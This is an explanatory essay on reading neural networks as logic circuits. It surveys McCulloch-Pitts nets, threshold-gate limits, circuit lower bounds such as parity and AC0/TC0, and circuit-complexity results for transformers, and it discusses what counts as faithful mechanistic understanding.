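# Can neural networks be understood as logic circuits, and how far can mechanistic understanding go?

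## What it would mean to read a neural network as logic

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that combines many copies of one simple operation, the artificial neuron. Training adjusts the numbers inside the function until it does something useful, such as labelling photographs or continuing a text. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers need to design only the training process, not the mechanisms that result, and that they almost never understand those mechanisms. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work them out by studying the network's internals.

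Logic is one form such a mechanism might take. Digital computers run on logic gates, devices that compute AND, OR and NOT on signals of 0 and 1. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed a model of the nerve cell that behaves as such a gate, and artificial neurons descend from that model. So one can ask whether someone could redraw a trained network as a diagram of gates and follow it, as an engineer follows the wiring of an adding machine.

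Discussions of this idea often conflate two claims. The claim that a logic circuit with the same behaviour as the network exists is true but nearly useless. Whether people can find a compact circuit and follow it is an open question.

### Neurons, layers and training

A neuron receives numbers x₁, …, xₙ. It multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products, and adds one further number, the bias:

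z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

It then passes z through a nonlinear function, and the result is the neuron's output, or activation. The textbook chapter *Neural Networks and Neural Language Models* uses the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0, is also common. Without a nonlinear function, a hundred layers could do no more than one layer can, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is only another weighted sum.

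Neurons that take the same inputs in parallel form a layer, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. Layers between the input and the final output are called hidden layers. In the simplest design, the multilayer perceptron, every neuron takes every output of the previous layer as input.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list four things that determine a trained network: its architecture, its data, its task and its learning rule. The task takes the form of a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on the data. The usual learning rule is gradient descent. Write θ for all the weights and biases together and L(θ) for the loss. Training starts from random values and repeats one step many times:

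θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

The gradient ∇L records, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight grows. Each update moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate η scales the step. The rule has no term that rewards making the network easy to understand. Researchers can, however, record every weight at every step, and Simon and colleagues attribute the difficulty of understanding the result to complexity rather than opacity.

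Current language models use an architecture called the transformer. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each one. Attention layers move information between tokens, and feedforward layers, made of ordinary neurons, transform the information at each token. The network then outputs a probability for every possible next token. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish the model itself from the software system around it, which picks a token and may also run searches or call tools. Mechanistic interpretability explains the model, so even a complete account of the probabilities could leave the behaviour of a complicated system unexplained.

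### Boolean functions and gates

A Boolean function takes inputs that are each 0 or 1 and returns 0 or 1. A truth table defines it completely by listing the output for every combination of inputs. With n inputs the table has 2ⁿ rows, and since the output in each row can be 0 or 1, there are 2^(2ⁿ) different functions. That makes 16 functions for two inputs and 65,536 for four.

A logic circuit is a network of gates, without loops, that computes such a function. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the longest chain of gates from input to output. AND, OR and NOT gates are enough to compute any truth table. Each row that ends in 1 gets an AND gate, with NOTs on the inputs that are 0 in that row, so that the gate outputs 1 on that row and no other. A single OR gate then combines the outputs of all the AND gates.

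To turn a neuron into a gate, replace the smooth nonlinear function with a hard step, so that the neuron outputs 1 when the weighted sum reaches a set threshold and 0 otherwise. This is a threshold gate. Its weights and threshold decide which logical operation it performs:

| Operation | Weights | Threshold | Outputs 1 when |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1, 1 | 2 | both inputs are 1 |
| OR | 1, 1 | 1 | at least one input is 1 |
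| NOT | −1 | 0 | the input is 0 |

AND and OR differ only in the threshold. A single threshold gate cannot compute every function, and the standard example is XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A threshold gate for XOR would need w₁ ≥ t and w₂ ≥ t, because it must output 1 when either input alone is 1, and t > 0, because it must output 0 when both inputs are 0. Then w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2t > t, so the gate also outputs 1 when both inputs are 1, where XOR should output 0. A network with two layers can compute XOR. One hidden neuron computes OR, another computes AND, and the output neuron gives them weights 1 and −1 and has threshold 1, so it outputs 1 only when OR is true and AND is false.

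### Two meanings of "circuit"

Interpretability researchers use the word "circuit" for a part of a neural network. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defined it as a subgraph made up of a set of features and the weighted connections between them. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, usually as a direction in the space of a layer's activations, meaning a particular weighted mix of its neurons. Here, "logic circuit" means a circuit made of gates, and "network circuit" means the part of a trained network that carries out one behaviour.

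Parts of a neural network can resemble logic circuits. Olah and colleagues studied InceptionV1, an image classifier, and reported network circuits that act as AND, OR or XOR over visual features. One neuron detects cars by responding to wheels at the bottom of its field of view and windows at the top. For dog heads, separate pathways detect left-facing and right-facing heads and suppress each other, and later neurons respond to either. This is an OR over the two cases, with some XOR behavior from the mutual suppression. But the logical description depends on a choice about which details to ignore, because the quantities are graded rather than 0 or 1, and Olah and colleagues mention many smaller weights whose role they do not know, even for curve detectors, which are among their best-understood examples.

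Other researchers are looking for literal logic circuits. *Cracking the code* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) describes a move toward "uncovering the exact logic circuits inside neural networks". Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several seemingly unrelated things, are an obstacle to both projects. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five, the one weight between them represents 25 connections that nobody can consider separately. The suspected cause is superposition, in which a network spreads its features across shared neurons so it can represent more of them.

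### Four standards of understanding

"We understand this network" can mean at least four things:

- Existence: some logic circuit gives the same outputs as the network.
- Readability: there is a compact circuit that a person can follow.
- Faithfulness: the steps in the reading match the network's own causal steps.
- Prediction: the reading lets someone foresee the network's behaviour without running it.

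Every neural network that runs on a computer has an equivalent logic circuit, because computers store weights as finite strings of bits and run networks on gates, but that circuit can be enormous. For a network with 20 binary inputs, one yes-or-no output, and several hidden layers of random weights, we could run all 1,048,576 possible inputs, write down the truth table, and apply the recipe of one AND gate for each row that ends in 1. The resulting circuit is exact. If half the rows end in 1, it has 524,288 AND gates, and reading them at one per second would take six days without a break and teach the reader nothing general. The gates also don't match the network's steps. Deleting one AND gate changes the answer on exactly one input, whereas a hidden neuron typically affects the answers on many. And the circuit predicts nothing that its maker hadn't already learned by running the network.

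For a network that outputs 1 when at least 11 of its 20 inputs are on, the same recipe produces 431,910 AND gates. Yet one threshold gate with every weight at 1 and the threshold at 11 computes the same function. Knowing that an equivalent logic circuit exists therefore doesn't let us distinguish this network, which has a one-line description, from one that may have none.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi make the general point using the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels for analysing information-processing machines: the goal of the computation, the algorithm, and the physical implementation. For neural networks, people know essentially everything about the implementation and often very little about the algorithm. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, observe that one can always describe a component as "a mathematical function", but that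 this description, though valid, is trivial.

Readability is harder to define because it depends on the reader. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that people understand a set of observations when they have a shorter description from which they could reproduce it. Compression alone is not enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original and explains nothing. Gauderis and colleagues turn the idea into an optimisation problem. They set a tolerance ε for how far the reconstructed behaviour of each component may differ from the real behaviour, then look for the shortest explanation within that tolerance. A person has to choose ε, and the choice depends on the purpose, because somebody who wants to steer a model roughly can accept a cruder explanation than somebody who has to certify it.

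Faithfulness is the standard that researchers most easily fool themselves about. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the explanation's intermediate values also match the model's activations at each layer. For example, the XOR network above computes OR and AND in its hidden neurons. A rival reading is that the first hidden neuron detects x₁ without x₂, the second detects x₂ without x₁, and the output is 1 if either is on. This reading is just as short and gives the right answer on all four inputs. It is false, though, because it predicts that both hidden neurons are off when both inputs are 1, and they are both on. It also gives the wrong output if we hold the second hidden neuron at 0 and set both inputs to 1. The network then outputs 1, but the rival reading predicts 0.

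So a reading can be compact and predict a network's outputs perfectly, yet still be wrong about the mechanism. This hardly matters when there are only four possible inputs. But a language model has far more inputs than anyone can check, and a wrong account of its mechanism may fail on the untested ones.

An explanation can also persuade people without accurately describing the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) follows Jacovi and Goldberg in distinguishing plausibility, which is how convincing an interpretation is to humans, from faithfulness. An explanation can have either without the other. The paper therefore calls for checks that an explanation could fail. For example, some explanation methods give the same output after researchers randomise the model's weights, so they cannot be explaining anything about the model. *From Approximation to Emergence*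 (2026) describes a more direct check, which replaces every internal variable outside the explanation with values drawn from a baseline and measures whether the behaviour persists. Even with this check, an explanation trimmed to its minimum may leave out variables that matter only on rare inputs.

Researchers have not agreed on a single score for how faithful an explanation is. Most criteria are averages over tests, while others are correlations between predicted and observed responses. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that existing criteria can rank the same explanations in different orders, so a claim that one explanation is "more faithful" than another means little unless its author names the measure.

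Some tests of prediction are stricter than others. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a modest one, in which an observer sees a model's answer, with or without an explanation, and guesses what the model will do on a related input. A useful explanation improves the guesses. Sharkey and colleagues set a higher standard, defining understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals.

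A third version concerns a network's average output rather than its output on individual inputs. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, use the weights of a particular multilayer perceptron to calculate its mean output over random inputs, without running it on any. Their method describes the distribution of activations at each layer by summary statistics (means, covariances and higher-order terms called cumulants) and works out how each layer transforms them. They prove that, for networks of fixed depth and width n and for small enough error targets, the method reaches a given accuracy about n times faster than sampling. In experiments on networks with four hidden layers of width 256, it beat sampling by a factor of more than 100 in some cases.

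Those networks had random weights, and Wu and colleagues call trained networks a key challenge. A random network presumably has no algorithm worth reading, yet its average output can be predicted from its weights. This kind of prediction, a mechanistic estimate, therefore does not require the network to be readable.

### First principles and reverse engineering

We could work out a network's logic either after training or before it. Reverse engineering starts from the finished weights. Sharkey and colleagues describe it as three steps: break the network into parts, form hypotheses about what each part does, and test them. Understanding from first principles would start before training, with the architecture, data, task and learning rule, and deduce which algorithm gradient descent will produce. For XOR, a reverse engineer might find that a trained network's hidden neurons compute OR and AND,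 or that they compute the alternative pair. A first-principles theory would predict which pair training tends to reach, and from which starting weights.

Simon and colleagues compare reverse engineering to biology, and they expect a mathematical "learning mechanics" to play the role of physics. Learning mechanics mainly describes coarse aggregate statistics of training, and they say it will be too low-level to answer questions of meaning by itself. They find reverse engineering still largely qualitative, in a field with no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description".

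Reverse engineering yields facts about one network, and someone has to check whether they hold for the next. A result derived from first principles would cover every network trained in the same way, and might show whether readable circuits are to be expected or are found only by luck. So far, though, reverse engineering has often come before theory. For example, a small transformer trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) learned a method based on Fourier transforms. Researchers understood the method only afterward, and theorists have since been trying to explain why such solutions appear.

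## The theory of neurons as logic gates, 1943 to the 1990s

The idea that a net of neurons computes logic is older than the electronic computer. Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist, and Walter Pitts, a young logician, began from the observation that a nerve cell either fires or does not. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943), they treated each firing as a proposition that is true or false at a given moment, and asked which propositions a net of such cells could express.

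### Nets without loops

Their idealised neuron has fixed wiring and works in discrete time steps. It fires if enough of its excitatory inputs fired at the previous step and none of its inhibitory inputs did.

McCulloch and Pitts showed how to convert a net without loops into a logical formula, and a formula into a net. A neuron's firing condition is an OR over every set of excitatory inputs large enough to reach the threshold, combined by AND with a NOT on each inhibitory input. If some of those inputs came from other neurons in the net, they substituted those neurons' firing conditions, and repeated this until only signals from outside the net remained. To turn a formula into a net, they drew small nets for a delay, OR, AND and "A and not B", then connected them in the order the formula required.

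These nets can compute "A and not B" but not a bare NOT, because a neuron with a positive threshold cannot fire when nothing excites it. Modern artificial neurons can compute NOT because their thresholds can be zero or negative.

McCulloch and Pitts worked through an illusion as an example. A cold object that touches the skin for a moment feels hot, while longer contact feels only cold. Let H and C stand for the firing of the heat and cold receptors. Two neurons then produce the sensations:

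heat(t) = H(t−1) OR [C(t−3) AND NOT C(t−2)]

cold(t) = C(t−2) AND C(t−1)

If the cold receptor fires at step 1 only, the heat neuron fires at step 4 and the cold neuron never fires. If contact lasts through step 2, the cold neuron fires at step 3. The net has only four neurons besides the receptors, so anyone can follow it and even find a mistake in it. The heat neuron fires after any cold contact ends, however long it lasted, which is more than the illusion requires.

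This is about as good as a logical reading of a network gets, but McCulloch and Pitts had designed the net themselves. They made clear that inferring a net from its behaviour is harder. Indefinitely many nets realise any one formula, and they warned that "inference from any sample of overt behavior to nervous nets is not unique".

### Nets with loops

A loop gives a net memory. A neuron that excites itself keeps firing once anything sets it off, so its activity means "the input fired at some time in the past", which no condition on a fixed number of recent steps can express. McCulloch and Pitts covered nets with loops too, but the logician Stephen Kleene found that part of their paper obscure and started again. Kleene (1951) worked out exactly what nets with loops can recognise. His memorandum, *Representation of Events in Nerve Nets and Finite Automata*, became a book chapter in 1956.

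He first explained why loops matter even for creatures that live a finite time. Suppose a man burns his hand on a stove on Monday. Without loops, one chain of neurons would have to carry the signal to Tuesday, a longer one to Wednesday, and so on. At one step every half millisecond, a childhood memory that affects behaviour fifty years later would need a chain of more than a trillion neurons.

Kleene's answer uses the finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states whose next state depends only on its present state and input. He started with conditions on a fixed stretch of input and allowed three ways of combining them: either of two patterns occurs, one pattern directly follows another, or one pattern repeats any number of times after another. He called the results regular events. Nets of McCulloch-Pitts neurons can recognise every regular event, and no finite automaton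 can recognise anything else. For example, "the input has fired an odd number of times" is a regular event, and an automaton can track it with two states.

The proof also gives a recipe for turning an automaton into a description. It describes all the input sequences that lead from one state to another by cutting each sequence wherever it passes through a chosen state, then describing the pieces, which involve one state fewer. The recipe always works, but Kleene admitted in 1951, when his examples were small enough to do by hand, that it usually gives a very complicated description when a much simpler one exists.

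Most of the later theory concerns networks without loops, and so does the rest of this section.

### What one threshold gate can do

A threshold gate compares a weighted sum of its n inputs with a fixed threshold. The possible inputs are the corners of an n-dimensional cube, and the gate divides the cube with a flat cut. It can compute a function only if one cut separates the corners where the function equals 1 from those where it equals 0. With two inputs, the cube is a square, and a threshold gate can compute 14 of the 16 Boolean functions. The exceptions are XOR and its negation, whose 1s are on opposite corners.

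OEIS's *Number of threshold functions of n or fewer variables*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of integer sequences, gives the counts up to nine inputs. The share falls very fast:

| Inputs | Boolean functions | Computable by one threshold gate | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 14 | 87.5% |
| 3 | 256 | 104 | 40.6% |
| 4 | 65,536 | 1,882 | 2.9% |
| 5 | 4,294,967,296 | 94,572 | 0.002% |

A single neuron is therefore very limited, and nearly all the logic in a network has to come from combining neurons. The two-layer XOR network described earlier is the smallest example. OR and AND each divide the square of inputs with one line, and the output neuron fires only for points between the two lines.

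Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert studied a more general version of this limit in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. The machine they analysed has detectors, each computing some Boolean function of part of the input, and one threshold gate that weighs their outputs. They asked how many inputs a detector must depend on for the machine to succeed at a given task. For parity, which is 1 when an odd number of the n inputs are on, at least one detector must depend on all n.

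To prove this, suppose no detector depends on more than k inputs. Then each detector is a polynomial of degree at most k in the inputs, and so is their weighted sum. Shuffling the inputs leaves parity unchanged, so the average of the weighted sum over all shuffles must fall on the correct side of the threshold. That average depends only on m, the number of inputs that are on, and is a polynomial in m of degree at most k. It must be below the threshold at m = 0, at or above it at m = 1, below it again at m = 2, and so on up to n. A polynomial that crosses a level n times has degree at least n, so k is at least n. XOR on a single threshold gate is the case n = 2, k = 1.

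People often remember the book as a proof that neural networks cannot compute XOR. It proved nothing of the kind about networks with a hidden layer whose neurons can depend on every input. That such networks can compute any Boolean function was common knowledge by then, and Minsky and Papert mention it. They did suspect that adding layers would lead nowhere useful, but this was a conjecture, and it aged badly. What the field really lacked in 1969 was a good way to train hidden layers. Frank Rosenblatt's learning rule for the perceptron came with a guarantee of success only when a single trainable layer was enough. (Whether gradient descent can learn parity, as opposed to whether a network can compute it, is another matter again.)

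### Most functions need enormous circuits

If networks can compute anything, how large must they be? In 1949 Claude Shannon answered this question for ordinary logic circuits, using only a counting argument that applies to almost every Boolean function.

Rao (2021), in *Tight Bounds for Circuits and Counting Arguments*, gives a version with explicit numbers. Suppose a circuit has s gates, each with at most two inputs. For each gate, a designer chooses one of three operations (AND, OR, NOT) and at most s possible sources for each of its inputs, which makes 3s² choices. Rounding up to 4s² covers the places where outside inputs and constants enter. The number of different circuits of size s is then at most

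(4s²)ˢ < 2^(3s log₂ s)

If s = 2ⁿ/(3n), the exponent is less than 2ⁿ because log₂ s is less than n, so there are fewer than 2^(2ⁿ) circuits. But there are 2^(2ⁿ) Boolean functions of n inputs, so some function has no circuit of that size. At a slightly smaller size, 2ⁿ/(4n), the circuits compute at most one function in 2^(2ⁿ⁻²). For 20 inputs, circuits with 13,107 gates compute at most one function in 2^262,144.

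A yes-or-no question about a black-and-white picture of ten by ten pixels is a Boolean function of 100 inputs, and some of these functions need more than 4 × 10²⁷ gates. This bound is close to the best possible. Shannon showed that most functions of n inputs need about 2ⁿ/n gates, and Oleg Lupanov later showed that about that many are enough for every function (Beame and Sabharwal, 2004). Lupanov used fewer gates than the truth-table recipe by computing all the functions of a small group of inputs once and then reusing them.

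Shannon's argument does not by itself show that trained networks are probably unreadable, because a trained network is not a random function. A network with a billion weights of 16 bits each can take at most 2^(1.6 × 10¹⁰) different settings, so a fixed design of that size can compute at most that many functions. There are about 2^(1.3 × 10³⁰) functions of 100 inputs. The network therefore computes one of the very rare functions that have small circuits, though "small" here still means billions of weights. The argument leaves open whether the function that training found has a far shorter description.

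It also gives no way to look for one. Shannon opened *The Synthesis of Two Terminal Switching Circuits* (1949) by separating analysis, working out what a given circuit does, from synthesis, finding a circuit for a given job. He thought analysis was comparatively simple and finding the best circuit was generally harder. Finding a compact logic circuit for a trained network is the harder kind of problem.

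Counting also does not identify any specific hard function. Umans notes in *Circuit Lower Bounds* that almost every function requires a huge circuit, yet theorists cannot prove even a super-polynomial lower bound for any problem in NEXP, a class that includes extremely hard problems.

### Parity and the limits of AND and OR

Theorists have had more success with shallow circuits. AC0 is the class of functions that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can compute when depth stays constant and size grows only polynomially with the number of inputs. Each gate can take any number of inputs. AC0 circuits can compare or add two binary numbers, but they cannot compute parity.

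A depth-two circuit that computes the parity of n inputs as an OR of ANDs needs exponentially many gates. Suppose an AND gate that can output 1 ignores one of the inputs. When the gate outputs 1, flipping that input changes the parity but leaves the circuit's output at 1, so the circuit is wrong in one of the two cases. Every AND gate that can output 1 must therefore depend on all n inputs, which means it outputs 1 on exactly one row of the truth table. Parity is 1 on 2ⁿ⁻¹ rows, so the circuit needs at least that many AND gates, or 524,288 for 20 inputs.

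Miklós Ajtai and, independently, Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser extended the result to every constant depth in the early 1980s. According to *On the correlation of parity and small-depth circuits*, Andrew Yao and Johan Håstad then sharpened the bound until it was essentially exact, with size growing as exp(n^Θ(1/(d−1))) at depth d, where Θ hides a constant factor.

These proofs use random restrictions, which fix most of the inputs at random to 0 or 1 and leave the rest free. A gate with many inputs almost certainly becomes constant, because a single 0 fixes the output of an AND and a single 1 fixes the output of an OR. The remaining gates near the inputs depend on only a few free variables, and one can usually rewrite small ORs of ANDs as small ANDs of ORs. Two neighbouring layers then have the same type of gate and can be merged into one. After a few rounds of this, the output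 of a small circuit no longer depends on most of the remaining inputs. Parity still depends on all of them, because fixing some inputs leaves the parity of the others or its negation, so a circuit that computes parity can't be small.

Parity is still a simple function to compute if the circuit's depth can grow with the number of inputs. For 20 inputs, a tree of 19 XORs is enough, which takes 76 AND, OR and NOT gates.

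Threshold gates don't need the extra depth. Build n hidden gates T₁, …, Tₙ, where Tₖ outputs 1 when at least k inputs are on, and give the output gate threshold 1 and alternating weights:

T₁ − T₂ + T₃ − T₄ + … ≥ 1

When m inputs are on, the first m hidden gates output 1 and the rest output 0. The alternating sum is then 1 if m is odd and 0 if m is even. For 20 inputs the circuit has 21 gates, while an OR of ANDs needs more than half a million. With two inputs, T₁ is OR, T₂ is AND, and the circuit is the XOR network. This is consistent with Minsky and Papert's theorem, since every hidden gate depends on all the inputs.

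The length of a network's logical description depends heavily on which gates count as basic steps, as with the earlier network that checks whether at least 11 of its 20 inputs are on.

### TC0, the class built for neural networks

TC0 is the class AC0 with majority gates added. A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1, and it can replace a threshold gate with a modest increase in circuit size. Ian Parberry and Georg Schnitger proposed TC0 in the 1980s as a model of neural networks of bounded depth, and it is still used as one. TC0 circuits can multiply and divide n-bit integers and sort lists of numbers. Theorists have since shown that transformers are in TC0, under certain assumptions about their precision.

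Very large weights add little to what the model can compute, because circuits with small weights and one more layer can compute the same functions. Replacing the hard step with a smooth sigmoid adds no power, as long as the weights stay polynomially bounded and the output is still yes or no.

Depth matters, at least between two layers and three. András Hajnal, Wolfgang Maass and colleagues proved this in 1987 with the inner product function, which takes two lists of n bits and returns the parity of x₁y₁, x₂y₂, …, xₙyₙ. Three layers can compute it with 2n + 1 gates, using n AND gates to form the products and the rest to compute their parity. With two layers of majority gates, the number of gates must grow exponentially with n.

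Nobody knows whether a fourth layer brings a similar gain. Theorists have not proved an exponential lower bound on the size of TC0 circuits for any explicit function, even at depth three. More is known about AC0. *Almost Optimal Lower Bounds for Small Depth Circuits* recounts Sipser's proof that, for every depth k, some functions with polynomial-size circuits of depth k need more than polynomial size when the circuit has one layer fewer.

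Larger questions about TC0 are also open. No one has proved that it differs from NC1, the class of circuits with two-input gates and logarithmic depth, or even that it doesn't contain all of NEXP, though hardly anybody believes it does. Eric Allender proved that the permanent of a matrix of 0s and 1s has no small TC0 circuits, but only for uniform circuits, where a single simple program generates the circuit for every input length. Allender and Michal Koucký later showed that if TC0 equals NC1, then for every ε > 0 there are TC0 circuits with about n^(1+ε) gates that evaluate Boolean formulas. A fairly weak lower bound, such as ruling out n^1.01 gates at every constant depth, would therefore prove that the classes differ. Such bounds are hard to prove partly because TC0 probably contains pseudorandom functions, and the usual style of lower-bound proof fails for classes that contain them.

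Researchers can use the theory to conclude confidently that a small AC0 circuit is not computing parity, but they can rule out very little for a neural network of several layers. This seriously limits the first-principles approach, because with a good lower bound a researcher could rule out some algorithms before examining the network.

### Translating a network gate by gate

Copying the arithmetic of a trained network is a more direct way to turn the network into a logic circuit than writing out its truth table. The number of gates this requires is easy to estimate.

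Suppose the weights and activations are 16-bit whole numbers. School multiplication in binary forms 16 × 16 = 256 products of single bits, each of which is one AND gate, and then adds up the rows. The standard layout uses 16 half adders, which add two bits, and 224 full adders, which add three. Built from AND, OR and NOT, a half adder takes 4 gates and a full adder 9. The total is

256 + (16 × 4) + (224 × 9) = 2,336 gates

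Adding the product to the neuron's running total takes a few hundred more gates, which brings the count to about 2,700 per weight. A network with a billion weights, each used once, becomes a circuit of about 2.7 trillion gates. The nonlinear functions add relatively few, since a ReLU needs only about one gate per bit. Better multiplier designs would reduce the count. Because trained weights are fixed numbers, an engineer could also leave out the additions for every weight bit that is 0, which would roughly halve the total, to well over a trillion. A language model that applies the same weights to every token needs either a copy of this circuitry for each token or a way of reusing it.

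This circuit is exact, and it is more faithful than the truth-table circuit because each neuron's activation has its own bundle of wires. Intervening on a neuron in the network corresponds to changing those wires in the circuit. The circuit still explains nothing, and its size is only part of the reason.

In the version of the diagram where the weights enter as 16 billion constant bits, replacing the trained weights with random ones changes only those constants. The gates and wires are the same whether the network recognises dogs, plays chess or performs no task, so they can't explain what it learned. That information is all in the constants, which were already available before the network was translated into a circuit. Hard-wiring the constants only moves the information into the pattern of which adders are left out.

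Most of the gates handle carries inside a multiplication. They have a definite logical meaning, but it concerns binary arithmetic, not dogs or chess. Predicting the circuit's output requires evaluating the circuit, which takes more work than running the original network.

McCulloch and Pitts showed that a fixed net with loops can reproduce the behaviour of a net that learns by changing its connections, but they added that "neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation". They thought learning in a real nervous system was a lasting physical change, and they used the equivalent fixed net because it made the logic easier.

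## What circuit complexity proves about transformers

A logic circuit has a fixed number of inputs, but a transformer accepts texts of any length, so theorists compare a transformer with a family of circuits, one for each input length n. They ask how the circuits' depth and size grow with n while the transformer's layers and weights stay the same. The theorems hold for every setting of the weights, so they apply to a trained model even if nobody has examined it. Most concern yes-or-no questions about strings of symbols, which the model answers in one pass.

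The answer depends heavily on the kind of attention. At position i, an attention head gives each position j a score sᵢⱼ and outputs a weighted average of the values vⱼ found there:

aᵢ = Σⱼ sᵢⱼ vⱼ / Σⱼ sᵢⱼ

This is soft attention, which real models use. Theorists often study hard attention instead, where the head copies the value from the single position with the highest score and breaks ties by, for example, taking the leftmost.

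### Hard attention: AC0 and temporal logic

Hao, Angluin and Frank (2022) proved in *Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers* that transformers with hard attention compute only functions in AC0. Their proof bounds the number of bits each position holds. At the start, each position holds its symbol, its position number and the string's length n, which takes about 2 log₂ n bits plus a few for the symbol. A hard-attention head copies from one other position, so a layer with H heads multiplies the bits per position by at most H + 1. After any fixed number of layers, each position therefore still holds at most a constant times log n bits. A truth table on c log₂ n bits has n^c rows, so the truth-table recipe can turn each function inside a layer into a polynomial-size circuit of depth three.

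The circuit must also find the position with the highest score. It compares every pair of scores in parallel. For each position, one AND gate then checks that no other score is higher, and another checks that no earlier position ties with it. A last layer of ANDs and ORs copies the selected position's value. Each transformer layer therefore adds a fixed amount of depth to the circuit.

This proof needs no limit on precision, but it allows the circuits for different input lengths to be unrelated. The polynomial bound can also be enormous, because the exponent of n includes the factor by which the construction lets the number of bits at each position grow. For 12 layers of 12 heads, that factor is 13¹², or about 23 trillion.

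Parity and majority lie outside AC0, so no hard-attention transformer can compute either at every length. For majority, this mostly shows that hard attention is a poor model of real attention. A soft-attention head that weights all positions equally outputs the fraction of 1s, and the next layer only has to compare that fraction with a half. The AC0 bound is also not tight, since *Logical Languages Accepted by Transformer Encoders with Hard Attention* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2023) gives a function in AC0 that hard attention cannot compute.

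*Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (Yang, Chiang and Angluin, 2023) gives an exact answer for a narrower model, in which each position attends only to strictly earlier positions and the model has no other information about order. Star-free languages are sets of strings that can be described with "or", "not" and "followed by", without unlimited repetition (the Kleene star). The strings ab, abab, ababab and so on form a star-free language, because they can be described as starting with a, ending with b and never containing aa or bb. The strings made of an even number of a's do not, because recognising them requires counting modulo 2.

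The proof uses linear temporal logic, in which "φ since ψ" is true at a position if ψ held at some earlier position and φ has held at every position in between. Suppose a head attends to the latest earlier position where condition S holds and reads off whether V holds there. Its output is exactly

(not S) since (S and V)

So attention layers can express "since", and formulas can express attention. The rest of the translation works because the model starts with only one value per symbol, and each layer turns a finite set of possible values into another finite set. Each possible value can then be represented by a true-or-false statement.

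This translation comes close to a general method for reading a network as logic, since it covers every transformer of this type and produces a formula with the same behaviour. But one step can make the description exponentially larger. The match also depends on details of the model. If positions can attend to themselves, the model can no longer distinguish ab from aab. If it receives suitable periodic position signals, it can recognise strings of an even number of a's. Yang and colleagues also proved that each extra layer adds power, since detecting k + 1 a's in a row, ignoring any c's between them, is possible with k + 1 layers but not with k.

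### Soft attention: TC0 and majority logic

The bit-counting argument fails for soft attention because an average over an arbitrary set of positions can take exponentially many values. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, restored the argument by assuming that every intermediate value fits in about log n bits, where n is the number of tokens in the text. For a million tokens, that is about 20 bits, which is enough to store a position number but not the whole text.

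Under this assumption, small truth-table circuits can again compute the scores, the divisions and the feedforward steps. The only new operation is adding n numbers, which threshold gates can do in constant depth. A transformer with d layers becomes a threshold circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2s)d, where s is the depth of the addition circuit. The depth doesn't depend on n, so the transformer is in TC0.

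Merrill and Sabharwal also proved that the circuits are uniform, meaning that a program with memory proportional to log n can print the circuit for any input length n. Non-uniform circuit families can "solve" undecidable problems, because the right answer for each length can be built in. Uniformity makes it possible to compare transformers with ordinary algorithms. For example, unless uniform TC0 equals P, the class of problems that algorithms can solve in polynomial time, no such transformer can solve all systems of linear equations. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extended the bound to far higher precision than any practical model uses.

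Merrill and Sabharwal attribute the limit to parallelism. A transformer processes all positions at once in a fixed number of rounds, which makes training fast but limits its ability to carry out long chains of dependent steps. Their bound applies to exact answers on sufficiently long inputs, so a transformer may still solve hard problems at the lengths people use.

In a companion paper, *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022), the same authors turned the circuit bound into a statement about logic. First-order logic over strings has the quantifiers "for some position" and "for every position". They add a third, M, meaning "for at least half of the positions". This sentence describes strings of a's followed by equally many b's:

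M i. a(i) ∧ M j. b(j) ∧ ¬∃k,ℓ (a(k) ∧ b(ℓ) ∧ ℓ < k)

At least half the symbols are a, at least half are b, and no b comes before an a. The string aaaabbbb passes, while aaabbbbb has too few a's and baaaabbb has a b in the wrong place.

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that for every log-precision transformer there is one sentence of majority logic that gives the same answer on every input of every length. An older theorem, by David Mix Barrington, Neil Immerman and Howard Straubing, states that this logic defines exactly the functions in a strictly uniform version of TC0, where a program can answer any question about a circuit's wiring in time proportional to log n for inputs of length n. To meet this condition, Merrill and Sabharwal padded the circuit for every transformer component to the same size, a power of two. A program can then find which component a gate belongs to by shifting the bits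 of the gate's number.

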